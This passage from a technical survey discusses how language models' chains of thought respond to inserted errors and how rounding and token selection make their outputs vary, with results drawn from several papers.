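- *Sycophancy.* The correct equation stays, but a new sentence claims that the problem's author believes a wrong one, such as 14 − 12 = 4.
- *Skipped steps.* The solution breaks off early with a request for the final answer.
- *Extra steps.* The correct solution stays, with irrelevant facts mixed in.

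The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points, the largest loss for any model, and how much the loss shrinks with each tenfold increase in model size, estimated from a fitted line.

| Corruption | Average loss | Largest loss | Reduction per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error | 18.0 | 58 (Ministral 3B) | 17.0 |
| Unit conversion | 8.6 | 33 (Ministral 3B) | 3.9 |
| Sycophancy | 2.8 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3.2 |
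| Skipped steps | 2.2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) | 3.1 |
| Extra steps | 0.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) | 0.1 |

The models ranged from 3 billion parameters to an assumed 1.5 trillion. The sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models are guesses, so the last column is approximate. For example, GPT-4o-mini is counted as having a trillion parameters, although its name suggests a small model.

Model size still mattered for arithmetic errors. The four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters lost between 29 and 58 points. GPT-4o-mini lost 25, and none of the other eight lost more than 8. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the error than without it.

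*Fragile Thoughts* also claims in its abstract that even the largest models lose 20 to 30 per cent after a unit conversion. The results table doesn't support this. GPT-4o-mini lost 20 points, but the other large models lost 1 to 8.

Models responded differently to arithmetic errors. In one problem, the corrupted step gave a total of 54 buttons instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved the wrong number and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the corrupted step read 40 − 7 = 89 instead of 40 − 7 = 33. Gemini 3 Flash labeled the 89 a typo and used 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would review the partial solution and recalculated everything, but never pointed out the error.

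GPT-4o-mini's answer resembles a chain that carries a disturbance to the end, while the other two resemble a contraction. But the corruption was always in the last step the model received, and the results are not broken down by how much of the solution remained, so they cannot show whether early errors fade more than late ones.

It is also unclear whether this corruption changes the state or the question. The model received the partial solution along with the problem, so both could count as parts of x. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) separates these cases by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. In its illustration, the model rejects the user's claim that 1 + 1 is 3 but does not correct the same claim in its own answer.

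### Early and late errors

In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the position of the error. They changed a number in correct four-step solutions to GSM8K problems and had Qwen2.5-7B, a model without special reasoning training, continue from the error. Its accuracy, originally about 96 per cent, fell by 14.6 percentage points when the error was in the second step, 29.6 in the third and 51.7 in the fourth.

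The loss roughly halves with each step that follows the error, which would suggest a γ of about 0.5 if accuracy measured distance. But complete repairs in some runs can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance at each step of correcting the error fully, and otherwise copies it unchanged. After two steps, a quarter of the errors remain, each at full size. The average error halves at every step, even though γ must be at least 1 because some runs copy the error.

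The position effect is uncertain. An appendix to the same paper reports nearly equal losses for numeric errors in the second, third and fourth steps (59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points). A large loss from an error in the last step would also be unsurprising whether or not the steps contract, because there is no later calculation in which the model could detect the error.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that earlier errors led to wrong final answers more often. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one reasoning step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The final answer was wrong in 33.5 per cent of cases when the error came a quarter of the way through the chain, 27.4 per cent when it came halfway and 22.5 per cent when it came three quarters of the way through. The share of wrong answers also rose with the number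 of steps remaining, from 19.7 per cent with one or two left to 41.0 per cent with nine or more.

With γ = 0.8, at most 13 per cent of a disturbance would remain after nine steps. That remainder could still change an answer if the leading options were nearly tied, so the result does not rule out a contraction. But if errors usually faded, one would expect the opposite result. Harder questions tend to need longer chains, which probably explains part of the trend, and Jia and Mu consider difficulty the main factor.

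Their results for Llama-3.1-8B are also hard to reconcile with the γ that Wang and colleagues fitted for that model, even allowing for the different questions used in the two experiments. The highest fitted value was 0.476, which would leave at most 2.4 per cent of a disturbance after five steps, yet the model gave a wrong answer after 57.2 per cent of the inserted errors.

### How reasoning models recover

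Models trained to produce long chains of thought recover more often. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine such models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. It altered each model's own chain at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of its length and sampled eight continuations. The alterations included wrong steps, false mathematical facts, random characters and the start of a chain on an unrelated topic.

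Most models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight attempts. Recovery was weakest in the smallest model, and early alterations generally did more harm than late ones. So the effect of position tends to contradict the prediction, even where recovery is common.

In another test, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps into reasoning chains for the logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. As the number of wrong steps rose from one to five, accuracy fell from 99.8 to 99.1 per cent for QwQ-32B, from 94.2 to 84.9 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 63.4 to 45.6 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The small drop for QwQ-32B is what a strong contraction would produce, because repeated disturbances of size d add up to at most d/(1 − γ) when each step contracts by a factor γ.

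The model that continues the chain matters much more than the model that started it. QwQ-32B solved 97.1 per cent of the problems when it took over an altered chain from the smallest model. The smallest model solved 67.1 per cent when it took over from QwQ-32B, about as many as when it continued its own chains. In the notation of the bound, recovery depended mainly on the step map f and much less on the state it received.

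A model can recover from an error without writing a correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) placed an arithmetic error at the start of a model's thinking, the text it writes before its final answer. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the error and recovered in 42.7 per cent of GSM8K problems and 81.9 per cent of harder problems from the MATH collection. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6 per cent of GSM8K problems, but in 55 to 78 per cent they left it in their thinking and still gave the right final answer. In one case, the thinking began with 3 + 4 = 6 and ended at $20, but the model's final answer was $18, which was correct.

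A model could reach the right answer despite a corrupted step by ignoring its chain and solving the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the question, so that the model had only the corrupted chain to work from. Some final answers were still right when the thinking was wrong, which suggests that solving the question again is not the whole explanation.

The same models rarely recovered in this way from their own mistakes. When their thinking on an unaltered GSM8K problem ended in a wrong result, the final answer was right only about 5 to 11 per cent of the time, depending on the model. These figures leave out mistakes that a model corrected while still thinking. Even so, inserted errors are probably easier to repair, because most are in problems the model can solve, while its own errors are more common in problems that are hard for it.

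How often a model notices an error is harder to measure than how often it gets the answer wrong. Jia and Mu used another language model as a judge to separate explicit corrections from cases where the tested model silently ignored the error. The share of recoveries counted as silent ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent depending on the judge's instructions, while the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

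Silent recovery can mean that the chain had little influence on the answer. On GSM8K, Gemma's answer was wrong after only 3.9 per cent of the inserted errors, and Jia and Mu attribute this mostly to shortcuts that bypass the written steps. A step map that ignores the state h and computes the answer from x alone has γ = 0, the strongest possible contraction. It recovers from any error in h because it doesn't use the earlier reasoning.

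### When the model writes "wait, that is wrong"

An explicit correction changes the path of the reasoning. Suppose a correct run calculates 7 × 26 as 7 × 20 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. In a second run, someone changes the 140 to 150. The model writes "wait, that is wrong", calculates 140 and then continues as in the correct run. If the latest number represents the state, the two runs compare as follows.

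| Step | Correct run | Corrupted run | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 150 | 10 |
| 2 | 42 | 140 | 98 |
| 3 | 182 | 42 | 140 |
| 4 | finished | 182 | none |

The correction is perfect, but the distance grows from 10 to 140 because the corrupted run is one step behind and the bound is for states with the same step number. Matching states by role instead would give a distance of zero after the repair, but γ^(K−j) does not bound that distance.

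Such delays are common in practice. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a single wrong step, the chains of eight of the models they tested became about 9 to 32 per cent longer, and those of a ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, became almost five times as long. The models also expressed doubt much more often right after an alteration, then returned to their usual rate within about five sentences.

To notice an error, a model must be sensitive to small differences in the text. The lines "7 × 20 = 140" and "7 × 20 = 150" differ by one digit, but a model that corrects only the second must continue very differently after each. This would be much harder if a reasoning step made the two states almost identical.

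Adding a single word can also affect whether a model recovers. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after an unrelated passage inserted early in a logic problem, the share of problems solved in most attempts rose by 20.5 percentage points. Adding it after an early wrong step raised the share by only 0.9 points, but most models already recovered from such steps without help.

### One constant for every kind of error

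The effect of a corruption does not depend only on how much text it changes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, extra steps could add several sentences but lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, while an arithmetic error changed one number and lowered it by 18. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the solutions with extra steps already contained the answer. But von Recum and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. Paraphrasing the chain up to a certain point usually preserved its meaning, yet lowered accuracy more consistently than false facts or wrong steps did. The paraphrased chains contained fewer expressions of doubt, and most models continued in the same confident style.

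The numerical size of an error also mattered little. Jia and Mu added 1 to a number, doubled it, or doubled it and added 3, and the share of wrong answers varied by no more than 4 percentage points across these changes on each of two tasks. For a correct value of 140, the changes give 141, 280 and 283. A bound based on numerical distance would allow the first change far less effect than the other two, but a bound based on embeddings might not, because different numbers are simply different tokens.

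In Jia and Mu's experiments, whether numerical or verbal corruptions did more harm depended on the task. On multistep arithmetic, answers were wrong after 64.5 per cent of numerical corruptions and 18.6 per cent of verbal ones. On an object-counting task, numerical corruptions did less harm than verbal ones by 8 points. Jia and Mu's statistical analysis attributes 98.8 per cent of the variation it can explain to the difficulty of the task and only 0.8 per cent to the kind of corruption, but it averages across tasks, which hides these large and opposite differences.

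These experiments don't rule out a single γ, because a Lipschitz constant only has to cover the worst case. But a γ large enough to bound the effect of an arithmetic error in a difficult calculation would give a very loose bound on the effect of an irrelevant sentence in an easy one.

### Why accuracy does not measure distance

An answer can be wrong even when the difference between two runs has shrunk. In the button problem, the error fell from 2 to 1 because the next step divided by 2, but 27 still counted as wrong. In a unit-conversion problem, GPT-4o-mini answered 9,600 seconds, which equals 160 minutes, but the scoring accepted only 160. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal advise caution with these results because many of the questions do not specify a unit.

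A successful outcome can also hide a remaining difference. This matters for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 54.8 per cent of 1,202 errors they had made themselves in desktop tasks and 32.8 per cent of 201 in web tasks, typically within two steps. *SecondChance* (2026) distinguishes correcting an error from recovering completely. In one set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26 per cent of errors when it had a repair plan, but never recovered completely. Across the benchmark, task success did not track recovery.

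Phan and colleagues found direct evidence that an inserted error can change a model's hidden states even when the final answer is still correct. They trained a simple classifier on the hidden states from the final answers to distinguish clean runs from corrupted runs that also ended in the right answer. At the best layer, it separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 for all four models.

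The classifier does not measure γ either. It could separate the two groups equally well whether their states differed by 0.001 or by 100, as long as the difference was consistent.

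## Token selection and rounding differences in running systems

A language model can write different text even when nobody has changed its prompt or reasoning. The scores it computes for the next token can vary slightly from run to run, and even a negligible difference can change which token is chosen.

Suppose the two leading tokens have scores of 2.000 and 1.999 and the software always picks the one with the higher score. If the second score rises by 0.002, the software picks the other token, and every later step has a different text as input.

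If the distance between two different tokens is defined as 1, the output has moved 1/0.002 = 500 times as far as the input. If the gap between the scores were 0.000001, a change of 0.000002 would be enough to change the selected token, and the ratio would be 500,000. Because the gap can be arbitrarily small, token selection has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible scores. A step map that includes this selection has no finite state constant γ either, unless its leading scores never tie.

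If the only possible inputs are actual texts, a finite constant always exists, but it may be too large to be useful. Suppose two prompts are 0.01 apart as vectors, and a near-tie between tokens leads their chains to final states 300 apart. The constant for the whole chain is then at least 30,000. For any perturbation of 0.01 or more, the resulting bound allows an output change of at least 300, which is the greatest possible distance between two states of length 150.

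In running systems, two runs on the same text often produce different outputs. The Lipschitz constant cannot explain this difference, because the perturbation δ is zero and the bound on output change is therefore zero too.

### How rounding changes the scores

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighboring numbers just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding 1 last rounds the total up to about 1.0078. If 1 is added second, each small number is added to 1 separately. Each is less than half the gap, so the result rounds back to exactly 1 both times. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the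 same result in both orders.

The order of additions varies because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, notes that repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data normally gives exactly the same result. But GPU programs divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Someone who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get slightly different scores.

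In the K-step bound, rounding acts as a disturbance that enters again at every step. *Induced Numerical Instability* gives a limit for a single function f with Lipschitz constant L. If rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u, *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) puts the error at no more than about

L·u·‖x‖ + u·‖f(x)‖.

The first term is the rounding of the input, which f may magnify, and the second is the rounding of the result. For BF16, u is about 0.004. Suppose a whole reasoning step were one such function, with L = γ = 0.8 and states of length 140. Each run's error would be at most 0.98 per step, so rounding could add up to 1.97 per step to the distance between two runs. Over a long chain, the total would stay below 1.97/(1 − 0.8), or about 9.8. A real step contains many rounded operations, so its error could be much larger.

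*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal et al., 2026) reports that small disturbances in a transformer's early layers either grow rapidly or disappear completely. Changes to the input below a certain size have no effect on the output. For somewhat larger changes, rounding errors dominate the result, and the real change in the input outweighs them only when it is larger still. A sampled estimate of smoothness that relies on very small changes may therefore measure the effects of rounding more than the model itself.

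### Where the outputs part

Yuan and colleagues tested how much rounding affects whole answers. They ran four models with greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token, in 12 settings that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the results in BF16. Each cell gives the figure for AIME'24 (30 competition problems) first, then the figure for MATH500 (500 problems).

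| Model | Questions with differing outputs | Average position of first differing token | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Standard deviation of length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100% / 99.6% | 46 / 65 | 9.15 / 1.04 | 9,190 / 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 100% / 100% | 67 / 77 | 4.60 / 1.59 | 9,349 / 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% / 90.2% | 82 / 104 | 1.71 / 0.83 | 211 / 53 |
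| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.3% / 77.6% | 22 / 38 | 1.92 / 0.94 | 119 / 124 |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, and their output lengths varied far more, partly because they could write up to 32,768 tokens while the other two were limited to 2,048.

The "up to 9% variation" in accuracy reported in the abstract is a standard deviation across 12 settings. Since the exact value is 9.15 points, the best and worst settings must differ by at least 17.5 points, or at least six of the 30 problems on this test. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about five problems out of 500, even though almost every text differed.

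In one pair of runs, the texts first differed where the model chose between "know" and "have". The first run gave these words probabilities of 49.75 and 43.91 per cent, and the second gave them 46.64 and 46.65 per cent. The probabilities in the first run correspond to a score difference of 0.125, which is one BF16 rounding step for scores between 16 and 32.

With FP32, almost all the differences disappeared. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, none of the AIME outputs differed. On MATH500, the paper gives the share that differed as 2.2 per cent in one place and 5.8 per cent in another.

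Thinking Machines Lab found the same effect in a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City.

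All 1,000 texts were identical when the GPU programs added numbers in the same order for every batch size. Such programs are slower. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26.

### Different texts with the same answer

In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) examined the near-ties and their effect on answers. They ran Qwen3-0.6B in BF16 on 150 arithmetic and science questions, stopped each output at 128 tokens, and compared the outputs with those of a reference method that processed one token at a time. Padding the prompts to a standard length changed 68 per cent of the outputs, and running four prompts together changed 69 per cent. Guessing several tokens ahead and checking them all at once, which some systems do to save time, changed 60 per cent. Repeating the reference method on 60 of the prompts changed none.

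All 296 first differences occurred where the top two scores were at most 0.375 apart, and 39 per cent occurred at an exact tie. About 11 per cent of all positions had a gap of 0.375 or less, so a 128-token output contains about 14 places where rounding might change the text.

The answers were much more stable. On the science questions, both outputs named an option letter in 192 of the pairs whose text differed, and the letter changed in only two of those pairs. Some outputs may have named the letter before the texts diverged, in which case it could not have changed. Most of the arithmetic outputs stopped before the final number, so Khan and R did not compare the arithmetic answers.

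Accuracy in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues does not measure how often answers change, because one answer that becomes right can cancel another that becomes wrong. Yuan and colleagues note that swapping "the" for "that" need not affect whether an answer is correct. Rounding differences therefore show that a tiny disturbance can change most of a text, but not that it usually changes the final answer.

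Several projects try to make outputs repeatable with less overhead. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size for each deployment instead of making the arithmetic independent of it. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens quickly, then checks them using a fixed order of additions and discards any that do not match. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes work toward identical results on different types of GPU.

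Making a system repeatable doesn't necessarily make it more robust, because near-ties remain and a small change in the prompt can still decide them differently. It doesn't necessarily make the output more accurate either. Khan and R compared their reference method with FP32 at 5,380 positions, and it preferred a different token at 34 of them. The method that checks several tokens at once, which is supposedly less faithful, differed from FP32 at only 24.

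### Sampling makes the probabilities continuous

The main reply to the discontinuity of token selection is that many systems draw the next token at random, using probabilities that change continuously with the token scores. If the only two tokens have scores of 2.000 and 1.999, softmax gives them probabilities of 50.025 and 49.975 per cent. Raising the second score by 0.002 swaps these probabilities, so each moves by only 0.05 percentage points. Under greedy decoding, the same change replaces the selected token every time.

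Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that softmax is Lipschitz with constant 1/2 under every p-norm. The example almost reaches this limit in the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute changes, because the scores change by 0.002 in total and the probabilities by 0.001.

Software divides the scores by a temperature τ before applying softmax, which changes this constant to 1/(2τ). It is about 0.71 at τ = 0.7 and 50 at τ = 0.01. As τ approaches zero, the constant grows without limit and sampling turns into greedy decoding. At τ = 0.0001, the change of 0.002 lowers the first token's probability from 99.995 to 0.005 per cent.

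Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before they sample, which brings back a jump in the selection probabilities. A common rule adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their total reaches at least 95 per cent. If two tokens have probabilities of 95.0 and 5.0 per cent, the rule keeps only the first. If the probabilities shift to 94.9 and 5.1 per cent, it keeps both, and the second token's chance of selection jumps from zero to 5.1 per cent. Yuan and colleagues used a 95 per cent cut-off in their sampling experiments, so the reply doesn't strictly apply to them.

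Even without a cut-off, a single sampled text can change abruptly. The software uses a random number to pick each token, and if that number lies close to the boundary between two tokens, a tiny shift in the probabilities can change which one is picked. Only the probabilities of the possible texts change continuously.

Yuan and colleagues' sampling results fit this distinction. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, they averaged the AIME accuracy over repeated runs in each of six settings. The standard deviation of these averages across settings was 1.7 points with 16 runs per setting and 0.37 with 64, far below the 9.15 points for greedy decoding across 12 settings. They attribute the remaining spread largely to limited precision, but the spread isn't evidence that rounding changed the model's probabilities much. Once one token differs, the rest of a run is effectively a new random sample,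 and new samples alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points with 16 runs and 1.1 with 64.

### How small shifts add up over a text

Small changes in the probabilities of each token can add up to a large change in the probabilities of whole texts. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is also the largest difference between them in the probability of any event, so the probability that the final answer is correct can't differ by more than this distance.

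Suppose that, after every text the two versions of a system might share so far, their next-token distributions differ by at most e in total variation. For each possible next token, take the smaller of its two probabilities. These smaller values add up to at least 1 − e, so one can draw the two next tokens together in such a way that they match with a probability of at least 1 − e. If they match, both versions have the same text again and the same limit applies to the next draw. All T tokens therefore match with a probability of at least (1 − e)^T, and the distributions of whole texts differ by at most

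1 − (1 − e)^T.

For e = 0.001, this limit is 9.5 per cent after 100 tokens, about 63 per cent after 1,000 and more than 99.99 per cent after 10,000. No smaller limit holds in general, because two versions can differ by exactly this amount. This happens if one always writes A and the other writes A with a probability of 0.999 and B otherwise.

The difference can also be much smaller. If one version writes A and B with equal probability at every position, and the other writes A with a probability of 0.501, e is again 0.001. But after 1,000 tokens, the distributions of whole texts differ by only about 2.5 per cent, because one extra A on average is hard to detect when the number of As already varies randomly from text to text.

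Yuan and colleagues measured how much the leading token's probability varied between settings before the texts diverged. The average standard deviation was between about 0.002 and 0.006 in BF16, and roughly a tenth of that in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. These averages indicate a plausible size for e, though they are not upper limits on total variation. With e = 0.003, the limit for 1,000 tokens is 95 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. So continuity under sampling does not by itself guarantee that a long chain of thought is robust, even to rounding.

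### Written text and continuous states

Token selection can also remove a rounding difference. If rounding changes the scores slightly but the system still selects the same token, the next step receives exactly the same text. The difference can remain, however, in the cache where the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for attention to use.

Khan and R used the method that checks several tokens at once and recomputed every near-tied token with the reference method, but left the cache as it was. Of 100 outputs, 58 still differed from the reference, compared with 61 without the correction. When they recomputed the cache as well, none differed. Two runs can therefore have the same text so far but different hidden states, and that difference can change which token is selected at a later near-tie.

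A model that keeps its reasoning in continuous states, such as a looped transformer, does not have to choose a token between steps. This removes the jump, but it also removes the selection that can keep small differences out of the next step's input.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a system in which the model receives a "soft token", the average of all token embeddings weighted by their probabilities, instead of a chosen token. The prompt stays fixed and each soft token replaces the one before it. The step is smooth and its states stay within a bounded region, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant there, but it does not always contract.

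The loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, so that tiny differences between runs grew, depending on the temperature and on a fixed vector that Jones added to the hidden states. In the smallest model, changing only how requests were grouped into batches altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. This happened in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁶ for numbers near 1. If each step enlarged such an error by a factor of 1.1, it would reach 1 after about 390 steps. The context in these loops does not grow as it does in an ordinary chain of thought, so the results can't be used to estimate how often ordinary chains of thought behave chaotically.

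In Jones's formula, the slope of the loop is the network's Jacobian multiplied by the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities, divided by τ. For two tokens with single-number embeddings 1 apart and probabilities p and 1 − p, the covariance divided by τ is p(1 − p)/τ. At τ = 0.1, this factor is 2.5 when the tokens are tied and about 0.0005 when their scores are 1 apart. As τ approaches zero, it grows without limit at the tie and approaches zero everywhere else. In this limit, which is greedy decoding, the loop erases almost every small difference but has a jump wherever two leading tokens tie.
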